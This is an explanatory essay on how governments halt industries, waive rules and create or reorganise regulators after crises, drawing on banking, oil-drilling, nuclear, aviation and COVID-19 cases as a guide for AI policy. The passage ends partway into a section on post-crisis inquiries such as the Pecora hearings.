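# How governments create, reshape or suspend regulators after a crisis, and what this suggests for AI

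## What a government can do to its regulators after a crisis

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for an industry. A banking supervisor, for example, tells banks how much capital to hold, and a nuclear inspectorate licenses reactors. Governments usually change regulators slowly, through consultation and ordinary legislation. After a financial crash, an epidemic or an industrial accident, they often move faster and go further. They stop an activity overnight, waive rules that hinder relief, order inquiries, and create, divide, move or abolish regulators. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have studied these responses for decades, mostly through oil spills, nuclear accidents and banking crises. In 2026 a series of serious incidents presented governments with the same choices for artificial intelligence (AI).

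### Crises, focusing events and policy windows

For the purpose of regulation, a crisis is a sudden, widely visible harm or threat that forces a government to act faster than its normal procedures allow. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) describes a crisis in terms of threat, urgency and uncertainty. Something people value, such as safety or savings, is in danger, and officials must decide soon what to do, before they know what happened or what would help. Even a large future pension deficit is not a crisis, because it isn't urgent. A crisis doesn't have to cause deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed few people but frightened a whole country, and the Cuban Missile Crisis ended without the disaster people feared.

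Boin and 't Hart also argue that a crisis depends on shared perception. An incident that officials normally treat as routine can become a crisis once journalists and elected leaders present it as proof that an organisation is rotten. This makes crises harder to count, since people may be more likely to call an event a crisis if governments later acted on it.

"Focusing event" is a narrower term for a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that pushes an issue up the agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the stricter 1997 definition by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, which adds that the event is relatively rare and that its harms fall, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention.

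DeLeo and colleagues tracked mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the US Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. They concluded that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both agendas without being a focusing event in the classic sense. It didn't qualify because experts had expected a pandemic, its harms had no geographical boundary, and it unfolded over months. An AI-caused harm could be sudden or gradual. A single attack on a power grid would be a focusing event, while officials would learn of a slow rise in automated fraud through statistics.

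Attention alone does not produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in 1984 with a model of three "streams", which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces to earlier work on how organisations match problems to solutions more or less by accident. The first stream contains the problems that compete for officials' attention. The second contains the proposals that experts, civil servants and lobbyists have already worked out. The third is politics, which includes who governs, what interest groups want and what mood the public seems to be in. A policy window is the limited time in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. A crisis supplies the problem but seldom the proposal, which is why much of the legislation passed after disasters was drafted years earlier. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill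 law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

### The possible responses

Nine responses cover most of what governments do to an industry and its regulator after a crisis.

| Response | An example | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the activity | The US Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 | A minister or regulator, by order |
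| Suspend rules | In March 2020 the US Transportation Department lifted driving-hour limits for truckers carrying medical supplies | A minister or regulator, by order |
| Hold an inquiry | President Carter appointed a commission two weeks after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 | A president, minister or legislature |
| Create a regulator | Congress founded the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the Wall Street crash of 1929 | The legislature |
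| Add powers to an existing regulator | Congress required drug makers to show the Food and Drug Administration evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 100 people | The legislature |
| Split or merge regulators | Britain divided its single financial regulator in two in 2013, after the banking crisis of 2008 | The legislature, sometimes a minister |
| Move a regulator | Japan took nuclear safety away from its industry ministry in 2012, after the Fukushima meltdowns | The legislature, sometimes a minister |
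| Abolish a regulator | Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, after the crisis of 2008 | The legislature |
| Do nothing | School shootings in the United States seize attention but seldom change policy, as DeLeo and colleagues note | Whoever can block a change |

Governments combine these freely. The Deepwater Horizon blowout alone brought a halt to drilling, a presidential commission and the break-up of the responsible agency.

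A government can also do a lot without restructuring its regulators. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, listed eight kinds of policy response, and only one is reorganising institutions. Officials can also replace the people in charge, demand more information from firms, tighten standards, raise penalties, hand some of the oversight to private parties such as insurers, pay for research into safer technology, or use economic incentives. Most of these attract less notice than a new agency, but there is no obvious reason to assume they achieve less.

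A government that does nothing to its regulators after a crisis usually still appears to act. According to DeLeo and colleagues, many laws passed after a disaster simply give more money to existing programmes, without anyone closely examining whether those programmes work. They warn against treating a new law as evidence that a government has learned anything.

### Who can act, and how fast

Presidents, ministers and regulators can act within days, and occasionally within hours. The US aviation regulator, for example, grounded all civil flights on the morning of 11 September 2001. But they can act this quickly only under powers that a legislature has already granted. A minister can close a mine or withdraw a licence by order if a statute allows it, but otherwise can only ask the companies to stop. How fast a government can act in a crisis therefore depends in large part on laws it passed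 beforehand.

Governments can sometimes also break up a regulator by order, without passing a law. Within a month of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US interior secretary began to break up the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. He could do this because a previous secretary had created the agency by order in 1982. Abolishing a regulator created by statute normally requires another statute.

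Legislatures usually take months, and often longer, to respond to a crisis. Congress passed its main aviation security law about ten weeks after the attacks of September 2001, which is very quick. The Oil Pollution Act came about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform, came 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. After a law passes, agencies still have to write the detailed rules. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, the historian Edward Balleisen (2014) estimated that the whole process often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to establish what caused a crisis and then to design and carry out a policy that deals with the cause.

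Courts can undo an order or a law. In June 2010 a federal judge blocked the drilling halt less than four weeks after the Interior Department announced it, and the department had to issue a new one. A challenge to the design of a regulator can come much later, as in a major recent example in the United States.

Independent agencies are regulators whose heads the government of the day cannot freely dismiss or instruct. Legislatures create them so that a bank supervisor, for example, can make unpopular decisions without waiting for a minister's approval. In the United States, a clause protected them by letting the president remove a commissioner only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress then created many agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence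 from the White House, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts.

The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The case arose after President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court. Because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the majority concluded, the president must be able to remove anyone who wields it. On the same day the Court upheld the protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, reasoning that it has a distinct historical tradition. The dissenting justices asked, among other things,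 why monetary policy alone should be exempt.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But dozens of other commissions have similar removal clauses, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes those clauses as legally precarious. After the next crisis, Congress probably can no longer create an independent regulator by copying the old model. It can still abolish regulators, reorganise them, break them up or take back their authority. But Justice Gorsuch observed in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his control, so in practice Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

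### Why the famous cases mislead

Almost every history of regulation lists agencies and laws alongside the disasters that preceded them. Balleisen's examples include nineteenth-century mining accidents, which preceded workplace safety rules, and the London "killer fogs", which preceded pollution controls. The pattern is real, but it is not enough to conclude that disasters produce regulators, or that a large enough AI disaster would produce an AI regulator.

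A list of regulators founded after crises can't show how often crises lead to regulators, because it leaves out the crises that produced none. For example, a historian might find 20 regulators that governments founded within three years of a disaster. That would be two in three disasters if there were 30 comparable ones in the period, but only one in fifteen if there were 300. Nobody can tell which is true by studying the 20 successes, and the disasters that led to no regulator are the ones people have forgotten. The historian would also need to know how often governments founded regulators in calm periods. Accidents are common enough that the sponsor of almost any safety bill can cite a recent one, even if the bill would have passed anyway.

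*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier complaint that the link between crises and regulation is so widely believed that hardly anyone has examined it. It also gives counterexamples. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps led to no significant regulatory change, while the American programme against acid rain, part of the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, was created without a preceding crisis.

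One remedy is to choose the events first and look at the outcomes afterwards. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and included failures as well as successes. His concept of a *potential* focusing event helps here, because a researcher can classify an event by its suddenness and harms before knowing whether it led to any law. Many of the disasters did little to mobilise anyone. Later work that DeLeo and colleagues review suggests that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that windows open as experience of the same problem accumulates. Statistical tests of the general claim also need to include disasters that drew little response, along with the famous ones.

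### What the "Policy Shock" cases can tell

*Policy Shock* (2017) is the most systematic comparison of how governments rework regulation after a crisis. Balleisen, Wiener, the economist Lori Bennear and the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec edited the book at Duke University. Their starting points were the financial panic of 2008; the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed eleven workers and put nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico; and the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami, with the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima.

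Of the book's ten case studies, three cover offshore oil: American policy from the Santa Barbara spill to the Exxon Valdez, the Nordic system of regulation, and the American reorganisation after Deepwater Horizon. Three cover nuclear power, including a comparison of France with Germany and a study of Japan. The other four cover finance, from the Great Depression in Britain, France and the United States to the euro crisis. Separate essays discuss the economics and psychology of risk, insurance, focusing events and the stories people tell about disasters.

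The book finds that government responses vary widely. They ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction, through stronger incentives or requirements for firms to be more open, to reorganised institutions and tighter standards. The book deliberately covers cases in which some change followed, because its aim is to explain how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. It is therefore good evidence that a crisis can lead to very different kinds of reform, but no evidence of how often a crisis leads to reform. The cases also come from industrialised democracies, and in most of them some public body already oversaw the industry when the crisis struck, so they are a weaker guide to an industry that has no dedicated regulator.

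In a conference talk three years before the book appeared, Balleisen proposed several factors that make a deep reform more likely than a cosmetic one. It helps if the government had already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked, if the harm is severe and has identifiable victims and villains, if the story that takes hold points towards a remedy, and if similar events follow one another. He also listed "proximity", which covers similarity as well as geography, so an accident abroad can feel close when the technology or the institutions resemble those at home. These factors were only headings in the talk and are better read as hypotheses than as results. In the same talk he asked whether Deepwater Horizon had brought only limited or cosmetic change, although the government had by then halted drilling and broken up the regulator. If the question is open even in that case, a reorganisation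 alone is weak evidence of deep reform.

Governments usually respond to a crisis in the same order, though the steps overlap. In the first weeks, officials decide what to stop and which rules to suspend. They or others then investigate what went wrong, while legislators try to pass a law before attention fades, often without waiting for the findings. The government has to decide what to do with the regulator that failed and, if it wants a new one, what powers, money and independence to give it. Any new regulator must then hire staff, write rules and begin to enforce them. Years later, people can assess whether it reduced harm and whether it lasted. Each step is relevant to how governments handled the AI incidents of 2026, to the regulators and emergency powers since proposed for AI, and to what governments would probably do if an AI system caused far greater harm.

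## Stopping the activity and suspending rules in the first weeks

Before a legislature has passed anything, officials can by order stop the activity that seems to have caused the harm and lift rules that get in the way of the response. A temporary official halt is called a moratorium. To lift a rule, a regulator can issue a formal waiver or use enforcement discretion, which means announcing that it won't penalise certain breaches of a rule that stays in force.

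Courts tend to review orders that halt an activity sooner than waivers that suspend rules. A halt costs particular companies money from the first day, so they sue. A waiver saves companies money, but its risks fall on people who may never hear of it. Few of those people sue, so a bad waiver can last until its effects become obvious.

### The bank holiday of 1933

By early 1933 thousands of American banks had failed, and depositors were withdrawing cash and gold from the rest. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed every bank in his state, hoping to prevent the failure of one large Detroit bank. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) describes how this set off the panic he had hoped to avoid. Depositors elsewhere took the closure as proof that banks were unsafe, and the currency held by the public grew by about a third in the month to 8 March. By 4 March every state had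 closed banks or restricted withdrawals.

Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933. At one o'clock in the morning on 6 March, he suspended all banking transactions nationwide until the end of 9 March. Banks couldn't pay out deposits, make loans or send money abroad. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* reports that Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had drafted the order for his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, who never issued it.

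Roosevelt's legal authority was doubtful. He relied on a section of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 that let the president regulate dealings in gold and currency. Congress had written that act for the First World War and seems to have intended it only for wartime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) explains. Congress met on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act that evening. Many members had no chance to read it before voting, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The act extended the 1917 power to any national emergency the president declared and approved everything Roosevelt had done under that power since 4 March.

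Ending the closure was harder than ordering it, because depositors might start withdrawing again as soon as the banks reopened. Roosevelt kept the banks shut past his own deadline while officials sorted them into three classes. Sound banks could reopen, weak ones had to reorganise first, and hopelessly insolvent ones stayed closed. The regional Federal Reserve Banks recommended which banks to license, and the Treasury licensed those it approved. The first banks reopened on 13 March, and two days later banks with 90 percent of the country's banking resources were operating again. Jabaily notes that about 4,000 banks never reopened.

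By the end of March the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash it had hoarded, and share prices had risen 15 percent on the first day of trading. Silber credits the Emergency Banking Act, which let the Federal Reserve supply reopened banks with as much currency as they needed and so in effect guaranteed every deposit. The economic historians Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore thought the holiday itself did little, and credited Roosevelt's later commitment to inflation and a weaker dollar. Wigmore also doubted, probably rightly, that officials could have examined so many banks so quickly. But the returning cash fits Silber's account better, because expecting a weaker dollar gives people no reason to start trusting banks.

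The power Roosevelt used remained available long after the emergency had passed. Later presidents used the amended section to impose sanctions on North Korea, Cuba, China and North Vietnam. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that Roosevelt's declaration was still in effect, and that 470 statutes gave presidents standby powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which a president must name the powers he is using and an emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. In 1977, 44 years after widening the 1917 act, Congress restricted it to wartime again.

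### The drilling moratorium of 2010

The Interior Department had much firmer authority to stop offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act lets it suspend any operation that threatens "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. The department still lost in court because of how it had explained its order.

Ten days after the blowout of 20 April, President Obama gave the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, thirty days to report on the safety of offshore drilling. Salazar delivered the report on 27 May. The next day he suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific for six months, and stopped work on 33 wells. Two days later his officials defined "deepwater" as water more than 500 feet deep. Wells already producing oil could continue.

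Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the rigs, and about 40 other companies sued on 7 June. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found no such connection in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010) and blocked the order on 22 June.

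Judge Martin Feldman's most embarrassing finding was that the blanket moratorium had been added to the report after its peer reviewers finished. According to the report's summary, seven experts chosen through the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them publicly disowned the moratorium. The draft the experts read proposed a halt only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and the moratorium's 500-foot threshold appeared nowhere in the report.

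Feldman also objected that the department had shown no danger at the 33 wells it stopped. Most of the rigs had passed inspection since the explosion. Salazar also had not considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules, although the regulations allowed that. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. He accepted that a suspension could be lawful if officials based it on a rational reading of the evidence.

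Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue another order. Six days later, one of his assistant secretaries told companies the same thing at a meeting in Washington, and an industry lawyer there took this to mean they should not spend money on resuming work. A federal appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's injunction, and on 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second. Writing for the appeals court in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Southwick (2013) later described the second order as the same as the first "in scope and substance".

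Salazar gave new reasons for the halt. His original memorandum had filled one page, while the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) ran to more than 20 and cited a large file of evidence. He also defined the halt by equipment rather than by the disputed depth line. It covered wells whose blowout preventers, the valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, sat on the seabed or on a floating rig.

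Salazar gave three reasons why drilling was too dangerous to resume. Nobody yet knew what had caused the blowout, partly because the failed blowout preventer was still on the seabed. The industry had no proven way to contain a deepwater blowout, and BP had been trying to contain this one for more than 80 days. Finally, the existing spill had tied up the clean-up equipment a second one would need. BP had reported in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels a day, but by early July it was averaging fewer than 900.

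He also set out the options he had rejected. One was to let drilling continue under existing rules. Another was to publish criteria for restarting lower-risk operations early, which he rejected because he didn't yet know enough to write them. He exempted relief wells and several kinds of maintenance. The halt was to end on 30 November, by which time he expected BP to have killed the well, new safety rules to be in force and the hurricane season to be over. He would lift it sooner if his officials showed that the three problems had eased enough. Legal Planet's *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010), a legal scholar's commentary, predicted that this order would survive a challenge.

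A regulator can formally end a halt but continue it in practice by approving no applications. Salazar ended the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. According to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010), an operator that wanted to resume drilling had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with all the rules. Many companies still couldn't drill, because they had no permits. In February 2011 Feldman ordered the department to decide five applications from one drilling contractor within 30 days. Snow's *Judge orders BOEMRE to act on Ensco drilling applications* (2011) reports that officials had taken about two weeks per permit before the accident.

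### Germany's three-month reactor moratorium

Germany's government had even less evidence about the plants it closed. In March 2011, within days of the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all the country's reactors. State ministries supervise reactors in Germany, so they issued the orders.

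They relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a supervisor temporarily stop a reactor that breaks the rules or endangers people or property. Nobody had found that any of the seven reactors had done either. Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute, pointed this out and concluded that the orders were probably unlawful, because a mere suspicion of danger wasn't enough. A document of the Hessischer Landtag, the state parliament of Hesse, records that state officials had discussed the fact that events in Japan did not directly apply to Hesse's own plant at Biblis.

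RWE, which owned Biblis, obeyed the order but challenged it in court. Hesse's highest administrative court found that the state ministry had no legal grounds for the order, and the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the state's appeals, as Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules* reports. The dismissal came on 20 December 2013, almost three years after the closure. It allowed RWE to seek damages but not to reopen the plant, because the legislature had passed a law in July 2011 that shut the seven reactors for good.

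Damages also depended on whether a company had challenged its shutdown order in the first weeks. The research service of the federal parliament, the Bundestag (2011), had warned that operators could claim compensation only if they did this first. RWE had challenged its order, but its competitor E.ON had not. In 2016, a court in Hanover rejected E.ON's claim for about €380 million, partly for that reason.

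The operators got more money from a separate dispute over the permanent closures. E.ON, RWE and others challenged the July 2011 law before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it but required compensation for some lost output and wasted investment (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016). In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion for the phase-out, though this sum is sometimes mistakenly attributed to the moratorium.

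### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed and killed 157 people. Less than five months earlier another MAX, flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had crashed and killed 189. China and then the European Union grounded the model within two days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified it, at first insisted that it had no basis for grounding the plane. It did so on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had behaved alike.

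Federal law clearly lets the FAA's administrator act at once on finding an emergency related to air safety. The order covered only two models, the 737-8 and 737-9, and had no end date. It lasted 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020). Investigators traced both crashes to flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor.

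The FAA ended the halt in an unusually orderly way. On 18 November 2020 it rescinded the emergency order and issued an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to correct an unsafe condition. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the directive, once published, replaced the order for the existing American fleet. Each aircraft stayed on the ground until its operator had completed the required work. Pilots needed new training, which regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had spent nine days evaluating together, and the FAA had published a draft of the training requirements for public comment.

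Feldman had complained that the Interior Department never considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new rules. The FAA took roughly that approach with aircraft, but it could not do so in the first weeks because it had not yet worked out what to fix. Even after it had decided on the repairs, victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to the review and to the agency's ties with Boeing (Flying, 2020).

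Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the MAX had returned to service. It addressed how the FAA had approved the plane. For years the agency had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The law made the FAA approve those employees individually, protected them from pressure by their managers, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that move an aircraft's controls without the pilot. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two later versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The emergency order, by contrast, had stayed in force until the repairs were ready.

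### Suspending rules during COVID-19

During the pandemic, American officials suspended rules far more often than they halted activities. Testing in the first months shows why they felt they had to suspend rules, and how they overcorrected.

Hospital laboratories in the United States often design their own tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long chosen not to enforce its review requirements for them. On 4 February 2020 the health secretary made a formal finding that allowed the FDA to authorise coronavirus tests quickly, under a lower standard than usual. The FDA then required laboratories to get this authorisation before using their own coronavirus tests. A procedure that Congress had created to speed up medicines and tests therefore added a step for the laboratories best able to help. For most of February the only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control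 and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and many state laboratories couldn't get it to work. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use tests they had checked themselves and apply for authorisation afterwards.

On 16 March the FDA relaxed its rules much further for antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. It let companies sell the tests without authorisation if they did their own validation, notified the agency and labelled the tests as unreviewed. More than 100 reached the market within weeks. Many were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved them.

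When few people have had a disease, even a small error rate can make many of the positive results from a test for past infection false. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have been infected. A test that detects 90 percent of past infections and gives a correct negative result to 95 percent of everyone else will find 45 of the 50, but it will also give a false positive to about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the positive results are then false, and a person who believes one may stop taking precautions. The FDA adopted those two percentages as minimum standards on 4 May, when it reversed its policy and gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for tests, acknowledged in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed.

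The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left its rules in force but announced that it would not enforce some of them. In a memo of 26 March 2020, its head of enforcement wrote that the agency did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling and reporting if the pandemic was the cause and companies kept records to show it. The policy applied retroactively from 13 March and had no end date. The reasoning was plausible, since laboratories had closed and inspectors couldn't travel. But monitoring is also how a regulator learns about illegal pollution, so excusing it made other breaches harder to detect.

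Nine states sued in May, and the EPA announced in June that it would end the policy on 31 August. A federal court rejected a separate challenge by environmental groups because they had not shown the kind of injury that would give them standing to sue. The economists Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson later found that air pollution rose more after the memo in counties with many industrial sites than in counties with few. This suggests that the memo increased pollution, but so much else changed in the spring of 2020 that it's hard to attribute the whole difference to the memo.

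On 19 May 2020 President Trump turned these exceptions into a general programme. Executive Order 13924 directed agencies to look for rules that might slow the economic recovery and consider waiving, changing or repealing them. It also directed them to review the temporary measures they had already taken and decide which to make permanent. President Biden revoked the order in February 2021.

Counts of the waivers depend on what people count. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 382 of its own actions in November 2020, and the Trump White House claimed more than 740 across the government. Both figures include trivial deadline extensions as well as major changes, and neither shows how many became permanent. Individual waivers had different outcomes. In March 2020 officials let stable patients in treatment for opioid addiction take home up to 28 days of methadone, which most had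 previously had to collect at a clinic almost daily. Studies found no clear rise in deaths from the change, and the government made it permanent in 2024. Congress has repeatedly extended wider Medicare payment for remote consultations without deciding whether to make it permanent, and the antibody policy lasted seven weeks.

The methadone waiver is the best argument for suspending rules in a crisis, because it produced evidence that regulators could hardly have obtained otherwise. They had worried for decades that patients would misuse or sell the drug, but had never tested that fear on such a scale. The waiver was useful as an experiment only because researchers could track deaths. Under the EPA memo, by contrast, officials suspended some of the measurements that would have shown whether the suspension was doing harm.

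### Posner and Vermeule's argument

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts can do little to constrain an executive in an emergency. They made this case in a 2009 article, *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, which compared the responses to the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Their book *The Executive Unbound* extends the argument.

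They first argue that only the executive can learn what is happening and act within hours. A legislature has hundreds of members who must agree, so it acts late. It then gives the executive broad powers because it can't write detailed instructions for a situation it doesn't understand. In 2008, for example, Congress gave the Treasury authority over $700 billion about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it.

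Posner and Vermeule think courts are slower still, since they must wait for somebody to sue. Judges also know less than the officials whose decisions they review, and don't want to be responsible for blocking a measure that might have prevented a disaster. They don't have to suspend the law openly to avoid this, because administrative law is full of vague terms, such as "arbitrary" and "reasonable", that they can apply leniently while the danger lasts. They become more willing to block measures afterwards, when the decision no longer matters much. Posner and Vermeule think the limits that work on a president are political. He still needs public support, and people have to believe that he is acting for the reasons he gives.

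The bank holiday fits this account closely. Roosevelt closed the banks on a strained reading of an old statute, and Congress approved the closure three days later in a bill that many members hadn't read. But he would have struggled to reopen the banks on such doubtful authority. If Silber is right, they reopened safely because the new act let the Federal Reserve back them. So even a legislature that can't stop an emergency measure may determine whether it succeeds.

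*Hornbeck* is the most revealing test because a court did resist. Judge Feldman blocked the order halting drilling 25 days after it was issued, while oil was still pouring into the Gulf, and bluntly called it arbitrary. Under Posner and Vermeule's theory, we would expect the court to defer. But drilling did not resume, because the companies knew that another halt was coming, and it was issued 20 days after the injunction.

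Feldman later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. The appeals court reversed him 2–1 in 2013. Southwick reasoned that the injunction rested only on the department's failure to explain itself and did not forbid a new moratorium, even an identical one. He called Hornbeck's victory "fleeting". Judge Jennifer Elrod warned in her dissent that this approach might encourage others to find ways around court orders.

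Posner and Vermeule were right, then, on the point that mattered to the companies. But the ruling led Salazar to disclose evidence, justify the scope of the halt, respond to the alternatives and say what would end it. It is harder to know whether this also caused the halt to end early, because BP had sealed the well by then, and that alone removed part of the case for the halt.

Southwick added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had found that the department lacked the power to impose the halt. An agency can fix a bad explanation in three weeks, but it can't give itself a power that the legislature withheld. The COVID-19 ban on evictions supports his point. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had banned many evictions from September 2020 to limit infections. In August 2021 the Supreme Court found that the agency probably had no authority to do so, and the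 ban ended. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the ban had already lasted most of a year. They could also point to Germany, where the courts found the closure of Biblis unlawful only after parliament had made it permanent.

That answer makes the theory very hard to disprove, because a late ruling can be explained away as too late and an early one as something officials got around. The cases support a narrower claim, that courts seldom restore an activity while a government is determined to keep it stopped, but can make officials give reasons and sometimes make the state pay. Courts do least to limit leniency, as the environmental groups learned when they challenged the EPA memo. The theory also explains little about the 737 MAX, where the problem in the first days was that the regulator hesitated to use a power that nobody disputed.

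### What separates a usable order from a fragile one

Four features explain much of the difference between the orders that worked and those that courts or officials soon undid: the evidence officials stated, the order's scope, its end date and the test for lifting it.

| Order | Stated evidence | Scope | End date | Test for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holiday, 1933 | A visible nationwide run | Every bank | Four days, then open-ended | A Treasury licence for each bank |
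| First drilling halt, May 2010 | A report with no argument for the halt | New wells in more than 500 feet of water | Six months | None |
| Second drilling halt, July 2010 | A long memorandum on three named problems | Drilling with specified equipment | 30 November 2010 | The secretary's judgement that the problems had eased |
| German moratorium, 2011 | No finding of danger at any plant | The seven oldest reactors | Three months | None for the individual plant |
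| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Data linking two crashes | Two aircraft models | None | From 2020, listed repairs and training |
| FDA antibody policy, March 2020 | An urgent need for tests | All commercial antibody tests | End of the emergency | None |
| EPA memo, March 2020 | Closed laboratories and travel limits | Monitoring and reporting nationwide | None at first | None |

The evidence need not establish what caused the harm, because officials rarely know that in the first weeks. In his second memorandum, Salazar gave this ignorance as a reason to stop and explained why it made further drilling dangerous. The false claim of expert support in his first attempt did more damage than any gap in what officials knew. An official with a doubtful case does better to describe the doubt, because a judge who finds one false statement will be suspicious of the rest of the file.

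A narrow order is easier to defend, but its scope must match how the harm spreads. Michigan's bank closure was narrower than Roosevelt's and did far more damage, because depositors elsewhere could still run on their own banks. The FAA could ground just two aircraft models because the evidence pointed to something they shared. Salazar's switch from restricting drilling by water depth to restricting it by equipment worked for the same reason. The export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's AI models in June 2026 also raise the question of whether the scope matched the harm, since other companies were building systems with similar abilities.

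End dates had limited effect. Roosevelt extended the bank holiday past its original end date, and the German government's three-month reactor shutdown became permanent. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date, and a fixed one would have pressed the FAA to let the aircraft fly before Boeing had repaired it. End dates are most useful for waivers, because the companies that benefit have no reason to ask for the waivers to end, and the people at risk may not know about them. The EPA memo was in effect for more than five months, and the agency set an end date only after the states had sued.

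Publishing the conditions for lifting the order shows companies what they have to do, and lets officials lift it without appearing to give in. Officials often can't set those conditions at the start, as Salazar found, but they can commit to a date for publishing them. In January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. It settled on an inspection procedure in less than three weeks, then let each plane fly again once it had passed.

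## Finding out what went wrong

The FAA could clear the 737 MAX 9 within weeks because everyone could see which part had failed. After most crises, people dispute the cause, and officials choose a remedy that fits the explanation they accept. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators at another plant had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed on the warning. A government that focuses on the valve will order better valves, one that focuses on the operators will order more training, and one that focuses on the lost warning will start to question how the regulator works.

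Legislators can investigate through public hearings, as the US Senate did after the crash of 1929. A government or legislature can instead appoint a one-off commission, which reports and then disbands. Some countries also have standing boards, whose permanent staff investigate every serious accident in an industry.

### The Pecora hearings

The Senate banking committee began investigating the stock market in March 1932 but made almost no progress for eleven months. Banks refused to hand over records, and witnesses dodged questions. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, told the senators that the exchange was "a perfect institution".

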